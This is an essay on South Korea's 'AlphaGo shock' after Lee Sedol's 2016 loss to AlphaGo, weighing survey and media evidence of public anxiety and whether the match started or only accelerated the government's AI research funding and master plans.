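# The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea and its effect on national AI policy

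## The match in Seoul and the public reaction

The "AlphaGo shock" (알파고 쇼크) is the Korean name for the public and official alarm that followed a match of the board game Go in Seoul in March 2016. Lee Sedol, South Korea's champion, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind. Two days after the last game, the government announced a plan to spend 1 trillion won on artificial intelligence (AI) by 2020. In the standard account, this was the start of Korean AI policy. Some observers think instead that the match sped up and expanded a policy officials were already preparing. Others think it provoked a hasty reaction that had little lasting effect. Each view depends on assumptions about how widespread the alarm was and what people were alarmed about.

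### Lee, AlphaGo and the five games

In Go, which Koreans call baduk, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. Hyung-Gu Lynn, a Korea specialist at the University of British Columbia, noted in a memo written during the match that the country had television channels devoted to the game, and that *Misaeng*, a webtoon and television drama, had recently made it even more popular. Lee had turned professional at twelve and had won 18 international titles. Lynn called him the most dominant player of the past decade, though by then he ranked fourth in the world.

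AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. DeepMind first trained the networks to imitate some 30 million moves from the games of strong amateurs, then improved them by having copies of the program play each other. At each turn the program estimated its probability of winning, and it chose a near-certain win by a point or two over a riskier win by twenty.

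Most people expected Lee to beat AlphaGo. The program had defeated Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, but Fan held only the second professional rank, while Lee held the ninth, the highest. Experts who reviewed the October games also found errors in the program's play. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported before the match that experts thought Lee might still win. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide. Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, expected a human victory of 5–0 or 4–1, according to Lynn. Outsiders could not judge how much the program had improved in the five months since it played Fan. The forecasts also reflected an older belief, recalled in *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, that Go was safe from machines for at least another decade.

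The match ran from 9 to 15 March at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul. Lee resigned the first game after 186 moves, though he had seemed in control for much of it. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was one that most professionals would not have considered, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. After that game, Lynn described palpable shock in Go circles and quoted Lee as "nearly speechless". AlphaGo won the match by taking the third game on 12 March. Lee won the fourth the next day and lost the fifth after 280 moves, the longest game of the match. He received 170,000 dollars, and the Korea Baduk Association awarded AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, its highest rank.

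The match drew a very large audience, although the firmest numbers come from China. Google reported on its Korean blog that tens of millions of people in China had watched live and that a hashtag for the match had drawn 200 million page views on the social network Sina Weibo. Its evidence for Korea was less precise. It cited a jump in sales of Go boards and a photograph of people on a street in Seoul following the 13 March game, which Lee won.

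*AlphaGo Case Study* (2017), a Korean paper on the social side of AI, compares the match to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In this comparison, Lee represented the human side, AlphaGo challenged it, and the onlookers were the judges. On this reading, AlphaGo's technical performance mattered less than the onlookers' acceptance of it, which depended on their long-held ideas about how humans play and think. This may help explain why a board game impressed Koreans in a way that a laboratory result would not have.

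### What people meant by the phrase

South Korea had a tradition of state-led catching up. Park Geun-hye had been president since 2013, and her Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning (the science ministry) ran AI policy. Large business groups such as Samsung, Hyundai, SK and LG dominated industry. *Now it's personal*, a 2017 South China Morning Post article, describes how export subsidies, a strong workforce and foreign capital took Korea from an income per head of 92 dollars in 1961 to the top of an international ranking for information technology in 2016. Park's popularity collapsed within the year for unrelated reasons. Gallup Korea (2020) put her average approval at 24 percent in October 2016 and at 5 percent over the last weeks of the year, and she lost office on 10 March 2017.

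Talk of shock began before the match ended. On the day of the last game, New Scientist reported that Lee's defeats had "put the nation into shock". According to the South China Morning Post, the same report cited a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of artificial intelligence and quoted Jeong Ahram, Go correspondent of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." On 12 March, the Chosun Ilbo, a conservative daily, ran an article under a headline to the effect that humankind would disappear by 2100 and that AlphaGo was the signal. However, Korean editors also used the word "shock" for other subjects. On 1 April, for example, the broadcaster KBS put it in the title of a programme about people living to 120.

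Mi-seon Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, studied the phrase as rhetoric. Maeng compared what experts and the media expected of AI before and after the match, focusing on a second buzzword, the "fourth industrial revolution", the World Economic Forum's name for a coming economic change driven by AI, robotics and connected devices. The Forum had proposed the idea shortly before the match, and the two expressions were soon used together. Maeng argues that their vagueness was useful because people with different aims could use the same words to mean different things. This "strategic misunderstanding" helped to widen and support a discussion of AI that was already under way. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, also credit the match with making ordinary Koreans familiar with AI, the fourth industrial revolution and "intelligent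 information", the government's term for AI combined with data and networks.

Maeng studied media coverage, which shows what journalists and experts were saying but is only indirect evidence of what the public felt. Even in the press, alarm was a modest part of the discussion. Soo-Sang Lee's *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) sorted by topic 1,210 statements from 525 articles on AI, published between January 2016 and June 2017 in the Chosun Ilbo and its progressive rival, the Hankyoreh. The AlphaGo shock itself accounted for 36 statements, or about 3 percent, while 58 concerned the future of jobs and 33 the harmful side effects of AI. Another 305 concerned uses of the technology in areas such as medicine, law and driving, and 180 concerned companies' products and plans. The two newspapers therefore presented AI far more often as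 something to buy or use than as a threat. However, the count covers eighteen months, which dilutes any alarm in March 2016, and it gives a front-page story no more weight than a paragraph deep inside the paper.

### Fear of machines and fear of falling behind

People used the term "AlphaGo shock" for two largely unrelated fears. Some feared that machines would replace or surpass human beings, and others feared that Korea had fallen behind the countries that could build such machines.

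Press coverage in March 2016 was mostly about the machines. A column in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun on 25 April had the same focus. In it, the literary critic Wook-dong Kim (2016) urged Koreans to teach young people literature and art before it was too late, warning that people might otherwise find themselves on their knees before AlphaGo again. *Us vs. Them* (Oh et al., 2017), a paper presented at a leading conference on human–computer interaction, is the closest study of this fear. It draws on interviews with 22 people about how they understood AI and how their views changed as they followed the match. Without quite realizing it, the participants spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human being, and they feared that it might one day return as a threat to their existence. The paper calls this relationship confrontational. The interviews can show what form the fear took, but not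 how many Koreans shared it.

Lee Sedol has since become an example of a worker displaced by a machine. He retired in 2019. In an August 2026 interview with Yeon (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*, he called himself in a sense the first person to lose a job to AI, because a player who has to study the machine's answers can no longer show others the way. He said he would still play the match again, but better prepared. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) reports that, at an event with DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, he called the match a stroke of luck that showed him how limited his perspective had been. In October, Lee Yoon-seo's *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (2026) reported on his new television series, "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which he tries window washing and other manual work.

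Some experts feared that South Korea was falling behind in AI. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that Korea was well behind other countries. He said the country had paid AI little attention before the match and now heard about it constantly as a government catchphrase, but had trained few "soldiers to fight that battle". Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at the technical university KAIST, saw a gap between media reports and the real state of the technology, and still saw little change in Korea, but was glad that government, business and the press had begun to see AI's importance. These comments, made a year after the match, are good evidence of how specialists saw the country's position but rather poor evidence of the public mood.

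The two fears call for different policies. A government worried about lagging behind will fund research and train engineers, while one worried about replacement will turn first to schools, unemployment insurance and perhaps regulation. The Korea Press Foundation, a public body that supports journalism, asked Koreans what they wanted from the government in response to the fourth industrial revolution. The most common answer was reform of secondary education (23.6 percent), followed by measures on unemployment and welfare (21.6 percent) and support for new technology (19.7 percent). The gaps are small, but the results do not suggest strong public demand for research spending.

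### Testing the claim of public anxiety

Claims that Koreans had become more afraid of AI circulated immediately, without figures to support them. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, cited news reports that many in South Korea now feared AI even more. The percentages at the top of the article came from a British Science Association survey, in which 60 percent feared that AI would take over jobs and 36 percent that it would destroy humanity.

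The closest thing to a Korean figure from 2016 can be calculated from a Korea Press Foundation poll. The foundation questioned 1,041 people in their twenties to fifties between 18 and 21 April, apparently in 2017. *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs*, the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's version of a Yonhap news agency report, gives the days but no year. In the poll, 89.9 percent believed that the fourth industrial revolution would shrink the job market. That was 24.3 points higher than in the same survey a year earlier, which puts the earlier figure at about 65.6 percent. Although 76.5 percent worried about their own jobs, 82.6 percent thought the change would benefit mankind.

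If the later round was conducted in 2017, the earlier one was conducted in 2016, probably in the weeks just after the match. In that case, about two thirds of Koreans expected fewer jobs at the height of the shock, and the big increase came over the following twelve months. This pattern fits better with a worry that spread gradually than with a sudden fright that wore off. The worry perhaps spread along with the slogan "fourth industrial revolution", which the pollsters asked about without singling out AI.

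None of these surveys includes data from before 9 March 2016, and without it nobody can show that the match made Koreans more anxious. Many were plainly worried in the spring of 2016, but they may have been nearly as worried before the match. The closest thing to an earlier baseline is Yun's *Survey on Intelligent Robots, 2015*, a study for the Korean Institute of Criminology. It presented members of the public and experts with scenarios of future robots and asked how useful and trustworthy they found them, and whether such robots might help prevent crime. Attitudes to crime-fighting robots are a poor substitute for attitudes to AI in general.

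Recent polling complicates the picture of a nation anxious about AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center interviewed a representative sample of South Koreans by phone in early 2025. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, compared with half of Americans, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported, and a median of 34 percent across all the countries. The National (2025) lists South Korea as the least concerned country, followed by India and Israel.

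Low concern in this poll does not mean enthusiasm. According to Pew Research Center, mainly excited people were not the largest group in any country, so the most common answer in South Korea must have been that excitement and concern balance out. People with mixed feelings about AI overall can still worry about its effects on work, and Koreans express much more concern when pollsters ask about work specifically. The Korea Times (2025) cites a Korea Press Foundation study from September 2025 in which 87.2 percent of 1,000 adults worried that AI might replace their jobs, although the study included only people who already knew of generative AI. A month later, a pollster working for the civic group Workplace Gapjil 119 surveyed 1,000 employees. Asia Business Daily's *Office Workers Anxious About AI* reports that 77.9 percent of them were concerned about growing inequality and 48 percent said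 that AI would replace jobs.

Pew's 2025 poll counts against the strong claim that the defeat left Koreans lastingly more fearful of AI than people in other countries, but it is very weak evidence of how Koreans felt in 2016. The technology has changed since then, and so has the adult population. The youngest adults in Pew's sample were about nine years old when Lee played. Feelings about AI can also change quickly. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, found that 44 percent of Koreans in 2023 were afraid of AI products or services. According to Asia Business Daily, that was 13 points more than the year before.

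## The case that the match set off Korea's AI policy

On 17 March 2016, two days after the fifth game, President Park Geun-hye met officials and business people to discuss AI. She said Korean society was "ironically lucky" because it had learned the importance of AI from the AlphaGo shock before it was too late. Nature reported the remark in an article on the government's new research funding. At the same meeting, the science ministry presented the Intelligent Information Industry Development Strategy (the March plan), which included a promise of 1 trillion won.

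Some observers trace Korean AI policy to the match. In slides introducing Korean policy to an audience in Thailand, Professor Junseok Hwang (2017) wrote that since the shock, the government "began to invest in AI sector intensively". Korea Exposé, an English-language news site, wrote that after the defeat the government overhauled its research strategy and pledged the trillion won. Its article wrongly places the match in the summer, which suggests that people were telling the story loosely a year later. Still, the order of events is right, and the documents of 2016 give a good deal of support to the view that the match set off the policy.

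### What the March plan contained

The government hoped that companies would add 2.5 trillion won of their own to its 1 trillion. The public money may not all have been new, since the state already funded research in the field.

A group of private companies was to found a research institute near Seoul, where they would share data and work on technologies they all needed. The science ministry wanted the institute to be a "pivot" for the country's AI research, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, and offered to pay for core projects once the companies had set it up. The government would lead a "flagship" research project. Its purpose, as Sung and Hwang summarise it, was to find services in which AI could be useful and try them out on a large scale. The plan also provided for basic research in areas such as supercomputers, chips modelled on nerve cells,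 brain science and industrial mathematics, and for training data specialists and software engineers ahead of demand.

The March plan responded almost entirely to the fear of falling behind and offered little to workers who expected machines to take their jobs. The government promised to address their concerns in a second, broader strategy later that year. The World Bank blog post *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by two of the bank's technology specialists, explains that this strategy would analyse how an automated economy might change society and propose policies to deal with it.

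At the same time, Park announced a council of about 20 civil servants and industry experts to coordinate research across the main fields and "drastically enhance productivity in R&D investment". South Korea's public spending on research was already among the highest in the region, at 0.99 percent of national income by GovInsider's figures, so she was apparently dissatisfied with the results more than the amount spent. The AI announcement thus came with a reform of the whole research system, and Park personally backed both.

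Another ministry had moved even sooner. On 14 March, with one game still to play, the trade ministry called experts from industry and universities to a meeting on the industrial uses of AI. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, an article in a Korean electronics newspaper, reports that the ministry planned to raise its yearly research support for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won. It also planned to set up a task force and to consult on ethics and on insecurity about jobs. The newspaper expected AlphaGo to be the "trigger" for state investment in AI research, though it thought the investment rather late. The forecast is valuable because it predates the March plan, and so shows that a journalist covering the industry saw the connection before the government had any reason to advertise it.

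The same article quotes an early objection from Lee Min-hwa, a professor at KAIST, who doubted that large government-directed projects were the right response. He preferred smaller challenge projects built on open-source software, and he thought changing the rules on big data and cloud computing was more urgent.

### From a plan for industry to a plan for society

In May the government wrote AI into its general technology policy. On 13 May a committee under the prime minister, Hwang Kyo-ahn, approved the K-ICT Strategy 2016, which covered the whole information and communications sector. The strategy already had nine priority industries, including software, information security and connected devices. The committee added intelligent information to the list and set target dates for particular products, Kim Yongjoo reported in ETNews. Exobrain, a program for answering questions in ordinary language,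 and Deep View, which interprets images, were to reach the market by 2018. A defence against cyber attacks based on machine learning was due by 2019, and an intelligent medical information system by 2021. Officials also wanted to use AI at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, including for automatic translation in seven languages. Exobrain and Deep View both predated the match, so some of the plan was existing work on a faster schedule.

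Preparing the broader strategy took the rest of the year. The cabinet took up the task in the spring. In May the government formed a council of officials and outside experts, which met three times by November. In July the government chose universities to host research centres for intelligent information and cloud computing. It held six public seminars between June and September, according to DataGovHub's *Republic of Korea AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University. A cross-ministry task force began work in September. The Information and Communications Strategy Committee, which had approved the K-ICT Strategy, adopted the finished plan on 27 December.

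The government published this December master plan in English as *Masterplan for the Intelligent Information Society* (2016). It is much broader than the March plan. Its tasks run to 2030, and its stated vision is a human-centred intelligent information society. Sung and Hwang group its contents under technology, industry and society.

On technology, the plan treated data as the source of future competitiveness. Agencies were to release their data in open formats suited to machine learning, and a national system would manage the data and link it to private platforms. DataGovHub also lists support for businesses that analyse searches, locations, purchases and social media, along with courses and certificates in big data. Another proposal would let companies share customers' personal information with one another if the customers agreed. On industry, the plan called for AI in core public services,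 medicine and manufacturing, with the state as an early user.

The December master plan differs most from the March plan in its social measures. With these, official policy addressed the fear of being replaced as well as the fear of falling behind. The plan called for education reform, a stronger welfare safety net, and measures to deal with automation and more varied forms of employment. It also called for legal changes and a code of ethics for a society in which people and machines live side by side, and for protection against cyber attacks and malfunctioning AI.

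Sung and Hwang welcomed the government's attempt to be comprehensive but criticised the result. They argued that the term "intelligent information society" remained confused, and that the plan paid too little attention to how AI would change the government itself and to whether people would accept the technology. They recalled that the Park government's earlier slogan, "creative economy", had caused similar trouble because it was vague. The plan's funding was modest relative to its ambitions. On the day the plan was adopted, the government announced 134.8 billion won for research and development in intelligent information technology, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government publishes 2016 Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society*.

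By then Hwang Kyo-ahn was acting president, because the National Assembly had impeached Park on 9 December. The work she had launched in March continued without her, at least until the end of the year.

### How a board game could move a government

Political scientists call an event of this kind a focusing event, one that is sudden, widely seen and moves an issue up the government's agenda. John Kingdon, the American political scientist who made the term familiar in the 1980s, described policy making as three largely separate streams: problems that people want the government to solve, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and the priorities of whoever holds office. Governments act when the streams come together, and a focusing event can help join them by making a problem hard to ignore. Thomas Birkland, who later studied the political effects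 of earthquakes and oil spills, narrowed the definition to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or hint at greater harm to come, and that the public and policy makers learn of at practically the same time.

The match meets some of these conditions better than others. Its dates were public well in advance, but the result was a surprise. Nobody was injured, though the result seemed to foretell harm. The match fits Birkland's last condition very well, because ministers learned the score of each game when everyone else did. The five games also kept the subject in the news for a week.

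The first step from the match to policy was attention. Maeng writes that the match sparked "huge and unprecedented interest" in AI, and no other account of the period disagrees. But officials also needed a specific problem that they had the power to address, and Korea's lag behind other countries suited them better than the fate of humanity. According to ETNews, a government technology agency put Korea 2.6 years behind the leading countries in AI. On 14 March the Hyundai Research Institute, a business think tank, published a report on where Korea stood in the age of AI. The institute argued that Korea, having grown strong in information technology, now had to secure a leading position in AI as well.

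The complaint had some substance, since Korea had more or less neglected the kind of AI that beat Lee Sedol. *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, Dong-wook Lee's paper on investment priorities, breaks down the 135.2 billion won that the government spent on the field in 2016. Brain research received 47.6 billion won, while machine learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion. The experts surveyed for the paper ranked machine learning first among the core technologies.

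The third step is a proposal that is ready when attention arrives. Some proposals already existed. Byung-woon Kim (2016) had submitted a set of recommendations, *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, to a journal in February, and the science ministry had its own ideas.

The last step requires a politician with the power to adopt the proposal, and there is good evidence that presidential backing mattered in 2016. Park presided over the meeting of 17 March, and in August her government made AI one of its National Strategy Projects, a group of large research programmes. Ju-hee Kim's *Kingdon의 다중흐름모형을 활용한 연구개발 정책혁신 과정 분석* (2017) applies Kingdon's framework to how those projects obtained their budgets. According to the paper, the projects began with the president's will and then went through a preliminary feasibility study, a review meant to curb irrational spending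 decisions. The paper finds irrational decisions in all three streams, and finds that the managers of the review, the ministry's planners and the expert advisers helped shape the outcome. But it takes the president's will as its starting point and studies what followed, so it cannot establish whether AlphaGo moved Park.

### How far the testimony goes

People close to the policy connect it to the match. Dong-wook Lee of the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), a public body that helps the government assess its research spending, writes that the government drew up and announced the March plan as the match raised public interest in AI. The World Bank post similarly describes the plan as a response to "soaring public attention".

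These statements carry weight because their writers knew the field, but they are less independent than they look. Dong-wook Lee lists the ministry's strategy among the paper's sources, and the World Bank post relies on the ministry for its description of the plans. The ministry had good reason to present its work as an answer to public concern. Sung and Hwang, who were more independent, are also more careful. They call AlphaGo the decisive trigger for Korean interest in an intelligent information society, but make the weaker claim that the shock and the fourth industrial revolution together hastened the preparation of policy.

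Later governments have continued to refer to the match. The *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) includes a speech in which President Moon Jae-in suggested that AlphaGo's victory might be seen as "just the beginning" of AI. In April 2026 the science ministry opened a forum of 42 experts on AI and society and, Digital Today reported, linked it to the tenth anniversary of the match. These references show that officials have found the match worth remembering, but they are not direct evidence of how anyone made decisions in 2016.

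The dates are better evidence, but they show more about the plan's timing than its content. Park met business leaders to discuss AI on 17 March, eight days after the first game, and spoke there of the AlphaGo shock. This is hard to explain unless the match set the timing. The match very probably also explains why the plan received so much publicity and why Park attached herself to it. But a ministry could hardly have designed a five-year programme in eight days, so there is reason to suspect that much of the content was older. ETNews had already named the institute, the flagship project and the plan for society three days before Park's meeting.

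South Korea was also not the only country making AI plans in 2016. SPRi, a Korean institute for research on software policy, listed other governments' initiatives from that year. Japan set up a strategy council for AI technology in April, China issued a three-year action plan in May, and the United States published two reports in October and a third in December. None of these countries had just seen its national champion lose, but AlphaGo made news everywhere, and its victory may have influenced their governments too. Britain is a clearer case, because its Government Office for Science published a report on AI and public policy in 2015, before the match was announced. The South Korean government habitually compared itself with richer countries, so it would have had reasons to follow them even if Lee had won. Whether it would have done so, and how soon, depends on what its officials were already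 preparing before 9 March.

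## The case that the policy was already forming

The Korean government had been funding AI for years before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, and in the winter before the match its researchers called for a bigger national effort. People who hold the second view accept that the match mattered, but think it sped up and enlarged a policy that was coming anyway. Their case depends on how much officials had planned before 9 March 2016, and on how much of the 1 trillion won the government would have spent without the match.

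### Programmes already running

The science ministry launched Exobrain, whose name means a brain outside the body, in May 2013. Yonhap reported at the time that 26 research organisations would take part and that the project would cost 107 billion won by 2023, with the state paying 80 billion and companies 27 billion. Exobrain was modelled on Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at a quiz in February 2011. The first stage had a budget of 42.8 billion won, ran to April 2017 and was meant to produce software that could compete with people on general knowledge. A second stage would add expert knowledge by 2020. The third, ending in 2023, would produce commercial software to advise lawyers, doctors and company managers.

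In the headline of its press release, which Byung-woon Kim cites, the ministry predicted that Korea's quiz champion in 2017 would be a computer. Officials were therefore thinking about a contest between human and machine almost three years before DeepMind held one in Seoul.

Deep View, a ten-year project to develop software that would give cities early warning of disasters, followed in 2014. A basic research project on machine learning began the same year with annual funding of 1.5 billion won, and another project, Super Brain, was to run from 2016 to 2021.

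After the match, ETNews reported a 2018 market date for Exobrain. The original schedule had left commercial technology to the third stage, starting in May 2020. The product planned for 2018 may have been a simpler one, but the change fits the second view well, that the programme predated the match but the urgency was new.

### Proposals from government researchers

Korean specialists were already measuring their country's lag in AI, and fear of falling behind was already present, before AlphaGo. A government agency put Korean AI software at 73.1 percent of the American level in 2013. In 2015, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory that led two of Exobrain's four parts, asked 18 experts and estimated the gap at 4.4 years. All 18 worked at ETRI, so the figure deserves some caution.

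On 16 December 2015, ETRI delivered a report to the office that supports the president's science advisory council. *Proposal on National Competitiveness Elevation and Business Innovation Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (ETRI, 2015) argued that Korea invested too little in AI and had no systematic national support for it, while the United States, the European Union and Japan were investing on a large scale. It recommended a specialist committee to combine the plans that ministries were pursuing separately. It also called for long-term research on modelling the human brain, a training programme, access for small companies to powerful computers and shared software tools, and rules that would permit new uses of AI unless the law specifically banned them.

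Byung-woon Kim was one of the researchers on that report and developed its ideas in the article submitted to a journal in February and accepted on 7 March, two days before the first game. Kim argued that the software subcommittee then handling AI was too weak to clear away legal obstacles, and proposed a control body for AI inside the presidential office. Kim also called for "flagship" research projects, in which universities, laboratories and companies would work on basic research, applications and products at the same time instead of one after another. Behind both proposals was a worry that Korea would be caught between Japan's advanced technology and China's rapid growth.

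Kim evidently revised the article between its acceptance and its recorded publication date of 31 March, since the references include a news story of 10 March and a web page consulted on 15 March. But two of the article's ideas are older than the match. Kim credits the diagram of flagship research to an ETRI seminar held on 19 January, and the coordinating committee appears in the December report. The proposal for a body in the presidential office is probably older too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

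The report and the article are poor evidence of a general demand for AI policy, because they are not independent of each other and ETRI stood to receive some of the money it was asking for. They are much better evidence that a worked-out proposal had reached the president's advisers.

AlphaGo was also part of the discussion before Lee lost. DeepMind's paper on the victory over Fan Hui came out in late January, and Koreans already knew that Lee would play next. In February, Kim, Ahn and Choo (2016) of SPRi explained the program to Korean readers in *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, a report financed by a science ministry fund. They wrote that the program was a significant achievement whatever happened in Seoul. They noted that few organisations in the world had the computing power to build it, and they asked for an environment in which Korean researchers could run experiments on that scale. Documents from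 February can show what people wanted before Lee's defeat, but not what they would have wanted if AlphaGo had never existed. ETRI's December report is better evidence on that question because its researchers finished it before the news broke.

### What the ministry had ready in March

A laboratory's proposal does not show that the ministry had a plan. The best test would be the science ministry's work plan of January 2016. If it included both the research institute and a plan for an "intelligent information society", the main elements of the year's policy predated the match. Press reports from mid-March describe both projects but do not trace either to the January plan, so the question remains open.

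The closest evidence is an ETNews article published shortly before the March plan. It reported that the ministry had decided to "speed up its work" on the intelligent information society and expected the institute to open in the first half of 2016. The phrase suggests that work had already begun, and a June deadline would have been ambitious for an idea only a few days old. But the English wording is imprecise, and AlphaGo had already won three games by then, so the ministry had good reason to want to appear prepared.

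On 14 March, China News Service (2016), citing Korean media in *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能*, reported that the ministry had created a team for the intelligent information industry. The team, made up of four civil servants and one researcher on loan from ETRI, had started work the previous week. The article attributes its creation to AlphaGo's three straight wins. This cannot be quite right, because the third win came on Saturday 12 March, at the end of that week. The ministry could have reacted to the first or second game, but it would have had only two or three days to set up and staff the team, including borrowing the researcher. It seems more likely that officials had arranged the team earlier and that journalists connected it to the biggest story of the week.

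The same article says the government would publish a large plan for the AI industry in April, covering both the institute and the plan for society. Park's government presented the March plan on the 17th. If April was the original date, the match brought the announcement forward by two to six weeks. The match may also have split the policy, since the institute came early while the plan for society took until December.

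However, the April date comes from reports published after the third game, and the ministry may have moved it by then. A senior official told reporters that the ministry would commit a huge amount of staff and money, and that AlphaGo's success had made the government think hard about its AI policy. So the match could have affected the plan's size as well as its date.

### Japan and the slogan from Davos

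Japan expanded its AI research without a match to prompt it. The communications ministry set up an AI study group in February 2015, and in May the economy ministry opened a research centre with 65 full-time and 45 visiting researchers. The education ministry planned to open a centre at the research institute Riken in 2016. The three ministries agreed to cooperate. According to a paper from Japan's Cabinet Office, the education ministry is responsible for basic research and the economy ministry for applications and standards. Byung-woon Kim, using figures from the newspaper Nikkei, puts Japan's public spending on AI research at 75 million dollars a year before the expansion and about 170 million in 2016.

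Japanese officials also took up the social effects of AI before the Korean government did. In February 2016 the communications ministry held the first meeting of a group on the effects of intelligent technology, with a discussion paper that covered the coexistence of people and machines. The Korean government addressed the same question in its master plan that December.

The new spending would have brought Korea to about Japan's level. The March plan implied roughly 216 billion won a year from 2017 to 2020, or about 180 million dollars at the exchange rate Kim used in February 2016. The closeness may be a coincidence, and the two governments probably did not count the same kinds of research. But Korean researchers were watching Japan, and a government that wanted to keep up would have needed an increase of about this size. The comparison does not show whether Korea would have committed the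 money that spring without the alarm over AlphaGo.

A rival explanation for the policy is the "fourth industrial revolution", the theme of the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2016, about seven weeks before the match. *4차 산업혁명 시대의 Enabler* (Kim, Moon and Hong, 2017), a survey of AI policy in leading countries, begins with remarks by the Forum's chairman, Klaus Schwab, at that meeting. It presents national AI policies as preparation for the change he described, with AI as the technology driving it. By mid-March, ETNews was already using the fourth industrial revolution to explain the race for AI. The full title of the Korean ministries' December master plan, as Sung and Hwang give it, describes the plan as a response to that revolution and does not mention AlphaGo.

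The slogan probably influenced how officials presented their policy. It may also help explain why an industrial strategy grew to cover schools and employment, since the Forum had published a report on the future of jobs that January. It explains much less about the research proposals, because ETRI had delivered its report a month before Davos. It also doesn't explain the events of 17 March, since nothing happened at the Forum that week and Park herself spoke of AlphaGo.

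### How much of the trillion won was new

Another argument for the second view concerns the budget. The match's effect on spending is the promised 1 trillion won minus what the government would have spent anyway.

Starting from the 135.2 billion won in the 2016 budget, Dong-wook Lee of KISTEP projected that spending would rise to 142.0 billion in 2017, 145.4 billion in 2018, 155.1 billion in 2019 and 166.4 billion in 2020, for a five-year total of 744.1 billion. Subtracting this from 1 trillion leaves 255.9 billion won in additional money, which Lee rounds to about 260 billion. On this estimate, the government was already going to spend about three quarters of the trillion.

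The 2016 budget was in place before the match, so the additional 255.9 billion won belongs to 2017 through 2020. That is 42 percent of the 608.9 billion won baseline for those years.

Nature's figures give a larger increase. The journal put spending for 2016 at 138.8 billion won, which leaves 861.2 billion of the trillion, or 215.3 billion a year if the government spreads it evenly over four years. That is 55 percent more than in 2016. The two results differ mainly because Nature's method compares future spending with the 2016 level, as if spending would otherwise have stayed flat. Lee's baseline grows by about 5 percent a year, so part of the rise would have happened without the plan.

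| Point of comparison | Existing spending, per year | With the March plan, per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISTEP baseline, average for 2017–20 | 152.2 billion won | 216.2 billion won | 42% |
| KISTEP figure for 2016, held flat | 135.2 billion won | 216.2 billion won | 60% |
| Nature's figure for 2016, held flat | 138.8 billion won | 215.3 billion won | 55% |

The middle row, which uses Lee's data with a flat baseline, gives 60 percent. Accounting for the expected growth in spending lowers this to 42 percent, while using Nature's higher starting figure instead lowers it to 55 percent. The 42 percent figure is better for judging the effect of the match, provided Lee's projection is sound.

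The National Strategy Projects announced in August 2016 included an AI project worth 768 billion won. Lee, writing after that announcement, still estimated the additional money at about 260 billion won, apparently counting the project as part of the trillion won rather than an addition to it.

These percentages also depend on a very broad definition of AI. Brain science received more than a third of the 2016 total, which was more than the 45.2 billion won for all the core AI technologies combined, including machine learning. Grants to research institutes made up 25 billion won of the total, and nine tenths of that went to the Korea Brain Research Institute and the Institute for Basic Science. A 2014 Korean law already tied AI to brain research, and the American and European programmes that ETRI admired were also brain programmes, so the officials did not invent this definition to inflate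 the plan. But most of this money went to work that had little to do with the methods that beat Lee Sedol.

The effect of the new money would therefore have depended heavily on how the government distributed it. If the government had put all 255.9 billion won into the core technologies, it would have roughly doubled their expected funding for 2017 to 2020. If it had raised every field's funding by 42 percent, machine learning would have gained less than 7 billion won over those four years. Lee recommended concentrating the increase on machine learning and a few other neglected fields.

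Byung-woon Kim, using a narrower count, puts the science ministry's own AI budget for 2015 at 38 billion won, 19 percent of what it spent on software research. A trillion won over five years is 200 billion a year, about five times that figure but only about 50 percent more than the 135.2 billion in the broader 2016 count. Most of the apparent increase probably comes from counting more research as AI rather than from new money.

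### Whether the earlier plans would have got the money

Supporters of the first view can accept most of this and still reply that governments collect many proposals and fund few of them. Even Exobrain was to get only 8 billion won a year from the state. Kim complained that the ministry's AI projects received less than 200 million won each on average and had to show results quickly. Korea accounted for only about 0.6 percent of the papers at the leading machine learning conferences over three years. Kim's request for a control body in the presidential office also suggests that AI did not yet have the president's attention. On this argument, ETRI had supplied the ideas by December, but they were funded because the match led Park to back them.

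The reply is a good one, and it also points to a weakness in the budget calculation. Lee's baseline is a projection of spending that nobody had promised. If a government with other priorities would have let AI funding stagnate, the match added more than 256 billion won, because it also protected money that ministries might have cut.

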